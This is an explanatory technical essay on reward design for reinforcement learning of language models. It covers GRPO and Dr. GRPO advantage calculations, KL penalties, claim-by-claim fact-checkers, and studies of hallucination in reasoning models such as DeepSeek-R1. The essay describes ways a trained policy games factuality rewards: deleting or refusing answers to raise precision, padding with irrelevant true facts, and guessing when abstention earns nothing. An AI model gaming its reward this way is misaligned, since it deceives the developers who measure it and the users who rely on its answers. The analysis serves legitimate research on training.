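# Reward design that penalises unsupported claims and preserves reasoning depth in language models trained by reinforcement learning

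## Rewards, unsupported claims and reasoning depth

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and a training update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They also use it to build reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long reasoning (the thinking trace) before they answer.

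Reinforcement learning has done best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the result. Factual prose is harder to score because an answer about medieval history, for example, may contain twenty statements, most of them right, one or two wrong and several that nobody can confirm from the sources at hand, and training requires a single number for the whole answer. Researchers call a false or unsupported statement presented as fact a hallucination. A reward that ignores hallucinations can teach a model to present guesses as fact, but one that punishes them bluntly can teach it to say little or to stop trying.

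The example throughout is the question "What is Magna Carta, and in what year did King John grant it?" The correct year is 1215. The *policy* is the language model being trained, and *reward model* here means whatever computes the reward, whether a neural network or a few lines of code.

### From four answers to one update

The usual update rule in this field is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of about the policy's size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples several outputs for the same question and takes their average reward as the yardstick. An output's *advantage* is its distance from that average, measured in standard deviations (SD):

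$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{SD}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy gives four answers about Magna Carta, and the reward is 1 if the answer contains "1215" and 0 if it does not. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. (Some code uses the sample formula for the standard deviation, which would turn the third column into +1.5 and −0.5.)

| Answer | Reward | Advantage, divided by SD | Advantage, undivided |
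|---|---|---|---|
| 1215 | 1 | +1.73 | +0.75 |
| 1225 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 |
| 1217 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 |

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output receives that output's advantage. The update therefore makes each token of the first answer more likely and each token of the others less likely, penalising "I don't know" exactly as much as 1225. If all four answers were right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the question. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such groups silent, and DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters them out.

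The last column leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* because the division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all outputs score alike. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a group split seven to one, where the standard deviation is 0.33 and the division roughly triples every advantage. In a group split four to four, it only doubles them. If the policy gets an obscure fact right one time in eight, a single lucky guess therefore receives an advantage of +2.65 with the division and +0.88 without it.

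Standard GRPO also divides each output's contribution by its length, so it penalises long wrong answers less per token. With an advantage of −0.58, each token contributes −0.0058 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens and −0.00058 in one of 1,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions, calling the new method Dr. GRPO, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with each method. Under standard GRPO, responses kept getting longer even as the reward gains slowed. Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter. Some of the growth in a thinking trace during training may therefore come from the way GRPO calculates its updates.

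The choice of variant may matter little for accuracy, at least in small models. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares the variants on grade-school arithmetic problems, using a one-billion-parameter model. After 80 training steps, Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% on two random seeds, while a single run of the standard version reached 52.6%. Dr. GRPO's average was about one point higher, which is less than the 1.5-point difference between its two seeds.

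### The KL anchor

Reward is seldom the only term in the objective. Most setups subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread their probability over possible texts, and the policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r\,] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

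where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference and $\beta$ the strength of the anchor. GRPO estimates the divergence token by token as $\rho - \ln\rho - 1$, where $\rho$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. Say the reference began its answer with "1215" 40% of the time and the policy now does so 80% of the time. Then $\rho$ is 0.5 and the penalty 0.19 before weighting. Now say training has instead pushed the opening of "I don't know" from 1% to 80%. The penalty rises to 3.4. With the coefficient of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* that comes to 0.14; with a coefficient of 0.001 it is 0.003, which is barely an anchor at all.

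Whether to keep the KL term depends on how the reward is computed. Liu and colleagues argue that a learned reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so the policy must stay close to that text. They set $\beta$ to zero because they use an exact rule, which they argue is accurate on any text. However, in the experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), where reward was rare and came only at the end of an output, GRPO without a KL term collapsed and its error rose during training. Those experiments trained from scratch and anchored the policy to a recent snapshot of itself, so their results are more about stability than about keeping old skills.

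An automatic fact-checker is more like the learned scorer than the exact rule, because it makes mistakes and a policy can drift towards text that it misjudges more often. The argument for dropping the anchor therefore does not apply to a fact-checker.

### What computes the reward

A *trained preference scorer* is a network that learns to predict which of two outputs to the same question is better, using judgments from annotators or other models. Its training doesn't require it to check dates, so a confident paragraph on Magna Carta with the wrong year may well score higher than a hesitant one with the right year.

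An *exact rule* has no such weakness where it applies. The one Liu and colleagues used gives a reward of 1 if the output contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. It can score an answer about the year of Magna Carta, but not an answer to "What is Magna Carta?", because no single string is the correct answer to that question.

A *judging language model* can grade anything, since it needs only a prompt, but it relies on its own memory for facts. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used one as a comparison method, to score overall quality from 0 to 10. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, consider even the best models too prone to hallucination to assess long factual answers, and use a judge only to decide whether an answer is better than one from a reference model.

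A *retrieval-based checker* fetches documents and compares the answer with them. Chen, Asai and colleagues propose one that gives the whole response a single score, 0 if anything in it contradicts the retrieved documents and 1 otherwise. Other checkers first split the answer into individual claims. Many reward models combine several of these parts. For example, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues add their judge's verdict to a claim-by-claim score.

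The two Chen teams use different checkers and also compute advantages differently. One samples four outputs per question and does not divide advantages by the standard deviation, while the other does divide them. Comparing their published results therefore does not isolate the effect of the rewards.

### False, contradicted and unsupported

Suppose the policy gives a fuller answer to the example question: "Magna Carta is a charter of English liberties. King John granted it on 15 June 1215 at Runnymede. The original text was in French. It remains an inspiring document." A search returns two snippets. One, taken from the sample evidence in *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), describes Magna Carta as "the charter of English liberties granted by King John on June 15, 1215". The other, invented for this example, gives Latin as the language of the original.

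| Claim | In fact | Against the snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Magna Carta is a charter of English liberties | true | supported |
| King John granted it | true | supported |
| He granted it on 15 June 1215 | true | supported |
| He granted it at Runnymede | true | neither supported nor contradicted |
| The original text was in French | false | contradicted |

A checker labels a claim as supported or contradicted based on whatever evidence it happened to collect, so the label can differ from whether the claim is true. The Runnymede claim is true but unsupported, and a third snippet could change its label. A false claim can also count as supported if the source is wrong. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) openly accept this. They define support relative to a source that readers trust, in their case Wikipedia, and don't try to settle what is true overall.

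In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had annotators compare 320 claims from language models with Google results. The annotators found 176 supported (55%), 9 contradicted (2.8%) and 135 inconclusive (about 42%). Because contradictions were so rare, the metric combines the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one class, "unsupported". The annotators found evidence against only 16 of the 144 claims in this class: the 9 contradicted claims and 7 inconclusive ones on which the search results disagreed with each other. In training, a penalty on the whole class would therefore fall mostly on claims that the search results gave no evidence against.

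The proportion depends on the evidence used, though. Min and colleagues checked 30 claims from the search-based system PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as not supported against full Wikipedia pages. They found that 43% were each contradicted by a single sentence on Wikipedia. For another 23%, Wikipedia didn't mention the claimed information, such as a film role missing from both the actor's page and the film's page. The sample is small, but it suggests that richer sources turn some inconclusive cases into contradictions.

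The choice of label also affects which claims the policy can make without penalty. A checker that penalises only contradictions, like the whole-response one above, would give the sample answer 0 because of the French claim. Without that sentence, the answer would get 1 even though it still contains the Runnymede claim, which the merged class would penalise.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

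Claims are checked individually because sentences and longer passages can mix true and false ones. Min and colleagues counted an average of 4.4 facts per ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences contained both supported and unsupported facts. Their metric, FActScore, breaks a text into *atomic facts*, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks each against Wikipedia. An answer's score is its *factual precision*, the share of its facts that the source supports.

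VeriScore, the metric of Song and colleagues, works in three steps:

1. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence, with the neighbouring sentences in view so that it can replace "he" with "King John", and lists the verifiable claims. It leaves out opinions, advice and fiction.
2. Each claim becomes a Google query, which returns up to ten results.
3. A language model compares the claim with the results. A claim counts as supported only if every part of it is.

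In the sample answer, "It remains an inspiring document" is an opinion, so it is excluded. Three of the five remaining claims have support, so factual precision is 3/5, or 60%. The *detail level*, the number of supported claims, is 3.

Those figures can change for the same text, depending on what the extractor counts as a claim. FActScore does not filter out opinions, so the "inspiring" sentence counts as a sixth, unsupported fact and precision falls to 50%. VeriScore keeps modifiers attached. Song and colleagues treat "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as one claim with three parts. By that standard, "King John granted Magna Carta on 15 June 1215 at Runnymede" is also one claim, and the missing evidence for Runnymede makes the whole claim unsupported. The answer then has one supported claim out of three, a precision of 33%.

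Precision doesn't measure how much information an answer gives. VeriScore therefore also computes recall, the number of supported claims divided by a target K and capped at 1, and takes the harmonic mean of the two, called F1@K. With K set to 6, the sample answer has precision 0.6, recall 0.5 and an F1 of 0.55. A one-sentence answer, "Magna Carta is a charter of English liberties", has precision 1, recall 0.17 and an F1 of 0.29.

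Published F1 values are not always calculated the same way. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that models make in a domain, whereas *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of *supported* claims. The recall formula in *VeriFastScore* counts all claims, supported or not, so padding would raise recall. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues regard K as semi-arbitrary and report the number of supported claims, which seems safer.

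Checking claims one at a time can miss errors in how they are combined, whatever the value of K. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a biography of Dick Hanley that scores 100% because Wikipedia supports every fact in it, even though some of the facts are about a football figure and others are about a swimmer of the same name. The checkers also make plain errors on individual claims.

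Checking every claim is also slow. Rajendhran and colleagues found that an average response of 14 sentences yields 23 claims and needs about 60 calls to models and search engines, which take around 100 seconds. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question, and checking them one at a time would take about an hour and three quarters. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues brought the time below five seconds per response by sending the calls in parallel, using a cluster of 32 graphics processors reserved for checking. Rajendhran and colleagues instead trained one small model to extract and judge all the claims in a single pass, which made the process 6.6 times faster.

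### Four things called depth

A reward that penalises unsupported claims is also meant to preserve the depth of the model's reasoning. Writers on the subject use "depth" for at least four quantities, which do not rise and fall together: the length of the thinking trace, accuracy on hard problems, behaviours such as backtracking (dropping a line of work and returning to an earlier point), and the amount of detail in the final answer.

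*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several studies that found that accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning trace, peaks and then declines. Wrong answers often come with longer traces than right ones. Models also reason at length on easy problems and too little on hard ones. One study in the survey found that trace length often reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data more than how much computation it needs.

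The evidence on reasoning behaviours is more mixed. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek made its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, and found phrases such as "wait" and "aha" in its responses before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its answers were not reliably more accurate when it did. According to work covered in the survey by Hu and colleagues, reflection while answering mostly confirms what the model has already concluded. Yet the same survey reports that models which already verify, backtrack and set sub-goals before training gain more from reinforcement learning, and that reflective traces in the training data raise accuracy at the first attempt. Training that removes backtracking might therefore leave a model's current test scores unchanged but make it a worse starting point for later training.

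Models that reason at length can give either more or less detailed answers than their non-reasoning counterparts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compared two such pairs of models on six sets of factual questions. QwQ-32B produced 27.3 supported claims per answer, compared with 21.9 for Qwen 2.5 32B. DeepSeek-R1 produced 27.0, fewer than the 30.7 for DeepSeek-V3.

The most useful definition of *reasoning depth* is how much the reasoning trace helps the model solve the problem, judged by accuracy on hard problems and by what the steps contribute. Trace length alone is weak evidence of depth, so neither stable nor shorter traces are enough to show whether training preserved it.

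### Saying less, or guessing more

If the reward penalises unsupported claims in the Magna Carta answer, the easiest way for the policy to improve its score is to delete them. Cutting everything after the first sentence raises precision from 60% to 100%, but the policy has learnt no history and no longer gives the year. The incentive to truncate is stronger than this toy case suggests, because Min and colleagues found that precision drops towards the end of a generated biography, so truncation removes the least precise part first. Refusing to answer also works, because FActScore averages only over the questions a model answers. ChatGPT declined 14% of the biographies and was scored only on the rest.

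Rewarding detail as well as precision prevents that exploit but allows another, in which the model adds correct facts that don't address the question. In an early run by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The response was high in both precision and detail.

Suppose the rule for the four short answers changes so that a wrong year scores −1 and "I don't know" scores 0. The rewards become 1, −1, −1 and 0, and the advantage of the abstention rises from −0.58 to +0.30, so training now reinforces it. On a harder question with three wrong answers and one abstention, however, the abstention's advantage is +1.73, the same as the right answer received before the rule changed. If longer reasoning would have solved that question, the policy has been strongly trained not to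 attempt it. The size of the penalty determines how confident a model should be before it guesses rather than abstains.

The thinking trace has the same problem once the checker reads it. A useful trace might read: "Perhaps 1225? No, that was Henry III's reissue, so 1215." The first sentence raises a false hypothesis and the second rejects it. A checker that extracts claims without regard to their role could mark the hypothesis as contradicted, and then a trace that never mentions 1225, or even an empty trace, would score better.

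A reward based only on the final answer avoids these problems but encourages guessing. Under the original rule, an abstention and a wrong year earn the same reward, so a guess can only help. Studies in the survey by Hu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made models less inclined to abstain, even on questions that have no answer.

False steps are also rewarded when the final answer is right. The trace "John came to the throne in 1205 and granted the charter ten years later, so 1215" reaches the right answer, although John came to the throne in 1199. The output earns an advantage of +1.73, which every token receives, including "1205". Measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. The survey describes experiments on synthetic tasks in which models reached correct answers through invalid traces, and in which training on corrupted traces did little harm to accuracy.

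The obvious fix is to score each step separately, and *DeepSeekMath* already does a version of this. A second kind of reward model scores every step, the method normalises the scores across the group, and each token receives the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. Suppose the false step about 1205 has a normalised score of −1.0 and two sound steps after it have +0.5 and +0.8. The tokens of the false step then have an advantage of +0.3, so the update still makes them more likely.

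## Measured hallucination in models that think before answering

If training on final answers encourages guessing, reasoning models should make more false or unsupported claims than comparable models that answer directly. Three research teams have checked this on released models, and all three compared DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Two found R1 less factual and the third found it more factual. Because they compared the same two models, much of the disagreement probably comes from what each team counted.

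Yao, Liu and colleagues recount in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) that developers' own reports had already given mixed results. DeepSeek reported that R1 did better on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, while OpenAI's system card of April 2025 reported more hallucination in o3 than in the earlier o1. Both o1 and o3 think before answering, so the OpenAI comparison is weak evidence about the effect of thinking itself.

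### Long answers

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues counted supported claims and used VeriScore to measure factual precision for two pairs of models. They compared R1 with V3, and QwQ-32B with the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell gives precision, then the number of supported claims per answer.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 73.6% / 33.8 | 56.7% / 42.8 | 75.0% / 43.1 | 65.3% / 42.1 |
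| FAVA | 57.8% / 25.2 | 44.3% / 34.0 | 63.0% / 36.6 | 50.8% / 32.2 |
| AlpacaFact | 65.7% / 27.4 | 53.1% / 36.3 | 66.9% / 35.2 | 55.5% / 30.0 |
| Biography | 26.5% / 10.1 | 15.5% / 10.7 | 39.8% / 24.0 | 31.8% / 19.0 |
| Factory-Hard | 22.6% / 8.9 | 13.9% / 8.8 | 22.3% / 10.9 | 14.8% / 8.0 |
| FactBench-Hard | 62.2% / 26.1 | 46.1% / 31.5 | 62.9% / 34.2 | 50.1% / 30.5 |
| Average | 51.4% / 21.9 | 38.3% / 27.3 | 55.0% / 30.7 | 44.7% / 27.0 |

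Both reasoning models had lower precision on every set. Longer answers offer more chances to err, which might explain QwQ's loss in part of the table, but not on the biographies or Factory-Hard. On the biographies, QwQ gave barely more supported claims than Qwen2.5 (10.7 against 10.1), yet its precision was 11 points lower. Dividing supported claims by precision gives a rough total of claims per answer, since the published figures are averages over many answers. By that estimate, QwQ made about 58 unsupported claims per biography and Qwen2.5 about 28. On Factory-Hard, a set of difficult, human-verified questions, QwQ again wrote far more and got no additional facts right.

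Length explains even less of R1's result. On LongFact, whose questions call for several paragraphs, R1 and V3 made nearly the same number of supported claims, but R1 made about 22 unsupported ones and V3 about 14. On the other five sets, R1 made fewer supported claims than V3, and a smaller share of its claims were supported.

Some of the unsupported claims may be true, especially if reasoning models mention more obscure details, which a web search is less likely to confirm. Because of the cost, Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers, so the size of this effect is unknown. I expect it explains some of the gap, but not all of it.

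Readers might well prefer the less precise answers. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o judge which model's answer in each pair followed the instruction better. It chose QwQ's answer 68% of the time in one pair and R1's 55% of the time in the other. A reward model trained on judgments like these would have favoured the less precise model in both pairs.

### Misconceptions and two-choice tests

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared twelve models in six pairs on three benchmarks. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 labels each answer truthful or untruthful. HalluQA is similar, with 450 questions in Chinese and GPT-4 as the judge. The question-answering part of HaluEval has 10,000 questions with two candidate answers each, and the model has to pick the correct one.

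Li and Ng report that the reasoning models hallucinated more on all three. The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct answers for the three pairs whose scores they print in full. The last row, GPT-4o and o1, comes from the same results but is not one of their six pairs.

| Without → with long reasoning | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
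| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

The steepest falls are in models that were never trained by reinforcement learning for reasoning. Four of the six reasoning models are *distilled*, meaning that DeepSeek fine-tuned ordinary Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1's text. Their scores show the effect of a small model copying a large one's reasoning. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts increased hallucination, and R1's output would contain many facts unfamiliar to a model with seven billion parameters. Only two pairs, R1 with V3 and QwQ with Qwen2.5, are therefore evidence about reinforcement learning.

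Even R1 and V3 differ in more than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek built R1 from the base model behind V3, but V3 was also trained as a chat assistant. R1 went through supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning before its reinforcement learning. Any of these differences could affect a truthfulness score. The comparison in the GPT-4o row is no better controlled, and it shows the opposite result on all three benchmarks.

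Another problem with HaluEval-QA is that both models scored below the 50% expected from random guessing on a two-choice test. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6%, and the ordinary Qwen model scored 38.4%. The models may systematically choose the false candidate, which was designed to look plausible. The scoring may also have failed to match some answers. The errors that Li and Ng examined by hand include incomplete outputs and mismatches with the reference answer, neither of which is a hallucination in the ordinary sense.

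The test also measures recognition. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies HaluEval's protocol as "binary hallucination recognition", and a model can recognise an answer that it fails to produce unaided. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found this with questions that reverse the order in which a source presents a fact. If a text says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a reverse question asks which band did so. Nearly all of the 13 models tested recalled fewer facts on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to answer freely, but the reverse questions were no harder when the models were given multiple-choice options. R1's 19-point deficit on HaluEval-QA is therefore weak evidence of how often it would make false claims in its own answers.

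To find out where R1 went wrong, Li and Ng took 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and sorted R1's errors by hand into four groups:

- **Faulty reasoning**, where a wrong intermediate step led to a wrong answer. This was the most common group.
- **Inconsistency**, where the reasoning was right but the final answer did not follow from it. This came second.
- **Overthinking**, where the trace contained enough to reach the right answer but went on to a wrong one.
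- **Other errors**, including the incomplete and mismatched outputs.

The count shows that the mistake appears in the trace, but it does not show that the trace caused it. V3 has no comparable trace, and Li and Ng did not examine the questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong. If R1 simply lacked a fact, the error would still appear first as a false step in its reasoning and be counted as a reasoning error.

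### Short questions, sorted by training method

Yao and colleagues tested whether the training method affects hallucination. They used SimpleQA, with 4,326 questions that its makers selected to be difficult for GPT-4, and 17,944 questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA. Models had to answer from memory, and a judging model, Qwen3-32B, compared each answer with the reference answer.

The reasoning models fall into three groups by training method. The first had supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning followed by reinforcement learning, the second had only reinforcement learning, and the third had only fine-tuning, mostly by distillation. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for the comparison model and then for the reasoning model.

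| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both stages | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Both stages | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| Both stages | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
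| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

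Every model trained with both stages improved on both benchmarks, while the other groups mostly got worse. Yao and colleagues conclude that using both stages in sequence reduces hallucination and that using either alone increases it. Hu and colleagues, whose survey shares an author with Yao's study, contrast this result with Li and Ng's and call the question debated.

The two results could both be true, because accuracy does not measure how often a model hallucinates. In an invented test of 100 questions, one model gives 24 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and declines 36. Another gives 28 right answers and 70 wrong ones, and declines two. The second is more accurate but makes almost twice as many false statements. R1 could therefore answer more questions correctly than V3 and still make more false statements. Yao and colleagues do not report wrong answers and abstentions separately, so we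 can't tell from their figures whether this happened.

The choice of comparison models also weakens the claim about training. Three of the four models in the first group are compared with a chat-tuned version or, for Qwen3-32B, the same model with thinking switched off. All eight models in the other groups are compared with what Yao and colleagues label base models, which have not had chat training. If chat training lowers accuracy on such questions, the first group had an easier baseline. The table hints at this, since Qwen3-32B without thinking scored 5.8% on SimpleQA, below the 7.8% of the much smaller Qwen3-14B base model. GLM-4-Z1-32B, the only model with both stages that was compared with a base model, beat it by 0.6 and 2.7 points. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they trained none of these models and did not control the data, the number of updates or the settings.

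Some of the losses may not involve false claims. Yao and colleagues describe two behaviours behind wrong answers. In *flaw repetition*, a model keeps returning to the same faulty idea, sometimes until it runs out of space without answering. In *think-answer mismatch*, the final answer differs from the one reached in the reasoning trace. One model's trace settled on Freddie Keppard as the founder of the Red Hot Peppers, but its answer named Fred Hager. Among DeepMath-Zero's wrong outputs on TriviaQA, 14.7% showed repetition and 4.3% a mismatch. Together, these make up roughly 12 of every 100 questions, so they would explain only about 12 points of the model's 20-point fall even if it would otherwise have answered all of them correctly.

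How much a model's weights changed also explains little of the loss. If training on mathematics overwrote stored facts, the models whose weights changed most should have lost the most points. But DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points, even though the average weight change in GLM-4-Z1-32B was nearly 300 times as large.

Calibration did not improve in all the models that gained. Yao and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question ten times, treated the share of samples that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence, and measured how far that confidence differed from actual accuracy. This error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B but rose from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B, even though Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the same benchmark increased by 1.7 points. Training can evidently make a model more accurate while making its consistency a less reliable sign that an answer is correct.

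### Does the mathematics blame reinforcement learning?

Li and Ng offer a theoretical argument that right-or-wrong rewards breed hallucination. Let $p$ be the chance that the model samples a correct answer, and $v$ the update that a correct answer produces. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each sample gives $v$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. The average update is then $pv$, and

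$$\text{variance} = p(1-p)\lVert v\rVert^2, \qquad \frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{size of the average}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

The standard deviation equals the average update when half the answers are correct, and is about ten times the average when one in a hundred is correct. Li and Ng infer that training on hard questions is unstable. But the variance is greatest at $p = 0.5$ and shrinks towards zero as correct answers become rare, so the noise is large only relative to a very small average update. The noise is also not inherently biased towards false statements.

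They argue next that a model must keep its outputs varied to find rare correct answers, and that this variety raises the risk of hallucination. But the studies that Hu and colleagues survey found that reinforcement learning tends to reduce the variety of a model's outputs, often so sharply that researchers have to work to preserve it.

Li and Ng's last argument is sounder. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so its update is zero. The same happens in GRPO when every answer in a group is wrong. This explains how a false belief can survive training, but not why a model would acquire new ones.

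The incentive to guess seems a more likely cause. It should produce more right answers and more wrong ones, which fits R1's gains on SimpleQA and its losses on long answers. However, none of the three comparisons reports how often the models abstained. Experiments that count refusals before and after training can test this explanation more directly.

### Switching thinking on and off

Comparing a model with itself removes differences in training. Two studies from 2026 do this with newer models, so they measure the effect of thinking while answering, not the effect of training a model to think.

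*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models in three kinds of world where a program can always determine the truth: small grid-based rooms with doors, fires and rising water; chess positions; and records from software tasks in a computer terminal. Perceptual questions are about something directly visible. Causal questions are about what would happen next, such as which floor tiles will still be passable after the water has risen for several steps. Uncertainty questions may have no answer in the evidence, in which case the model should say that it can't tell.

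The table gives the percentage of wrong answers with thinking off, then at the medium setting. A dash marks a comparison the study does not include.

| World and question type | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, perceptual | 2.8 → 1.1 | 3.7 → 1.7 | 0.3 → 0.4 |
| Grid, causal | 19.7 → 24.0 | 20.1 → 25.2 | 24.5 → 25.3 |
| Chess, perceptual | 33.3 → 10.7 | 28.0 → 22.7 | 47.3 → 0.0 |
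| Chess, causal | 49.0 → 44.0 | 50.0 → 48.0 | 43.0 → 1.0 |
| Terminal, causal | 10.4 → 9.4 | – | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Terminal, uncertainty | 41.3 → 36.5 | – | 19.2 → 23.1 |

In the grid rooms, thinking made both Claude models better at reading the current state but worse at predicting what would follow. More thinking did not fix this. Sonnet's causal error rate was 25.9% at the high thinking setting and 27.1% at the maximum. Liu, Gangal and colleagues suggest that a longer prediction gives the model more opportunities to invent an intermediate state, but they did not examine the traces to test this. The pattern also did not hold in the other worlds. In chess, thinking reduced causal errors for all three models and nearly eliminated them for GPT-5.5.

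In one grid-room puzzle, Opus made more errors when a notice board correctly stated the rules (42.0%) than when it had to infer them without a board (28.4%). If written text can distract a model from what it has observed, its own thinking trace might do so too, though nobody has tested this.

On the uncertainty questions from the terminal, of which there were only about 107, GPT-5.5 gave unjustified definite answers somewhat more often with low or medium thinking than with none, and less often with high thinking. The difference between no thinking and medium thinking is roughly four answers. That is too small to show that thinking discourages abstention, but it is a reason to measure abstention separately.

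*HalluWorld* also defines hallucination broadly. It treats miscounting captured chess pieces as a hallucination, whereas most people would call it a mistake. Models with thinking could write up to 16,384 tokens, while the others had 256 for the whole answer, so some of the improvement in chess may come simply from having room to work through the moves.

Calderon and colleagues looked at plain factual recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models on each, with and without thinking. Their aim was to separate facts that a model has never stored from facts that it has stored but can't retrieve. For each question $q$ they collected eight responses and computed

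$$g(q) = \frac{\text{correct responses}}{\text{correct responses} + \text{incorrect responses}}$$

A fact counts as *encoded* (stored) if the model can supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. The model must score above 0.5 on at least one of two such tasks, with thinking off. The test for *known* is deliberately stricter and requires the model to score above 0.5 on all four ordinary questions about the fact, two in each direction.

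GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without thinking, and 11% or 12% with thinking. In models built to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but did not know directly. It recovered at most 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded.

That difference suggests that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has stored, since better guessing should also help with facts the model has not stored. Models also answered more consistently when they thought, which counts against another explanation Calderon and colleagues considered, that thinking produces more varied answers and one may be right by luck. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, recall rose by 20.1 points on facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and by 11.3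 points on facts from the most-visited.

The strict definition of knowing may exaggerate individual recoveries. If a model always answers three of the four questions correctly but gets the last one right in only four of eight responses, the fact counts as unknown, and one more correct response would make it count as known. Calderon and colleagues report similar findings with other thresholds, so the strict definition is unlikely to account for the overall pattern.

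This result means that rewarding a model for cutting its thinking trace can reduce its factual recall as well as its mathematical ability. The frontier models could recall 10% to 20% of the facts only by thinking, although none of the questions required multi-step deduction. A reward that taught those models to answer immediately would therefore produce more wrong answers, even though their stored knowledge would be unchanged.

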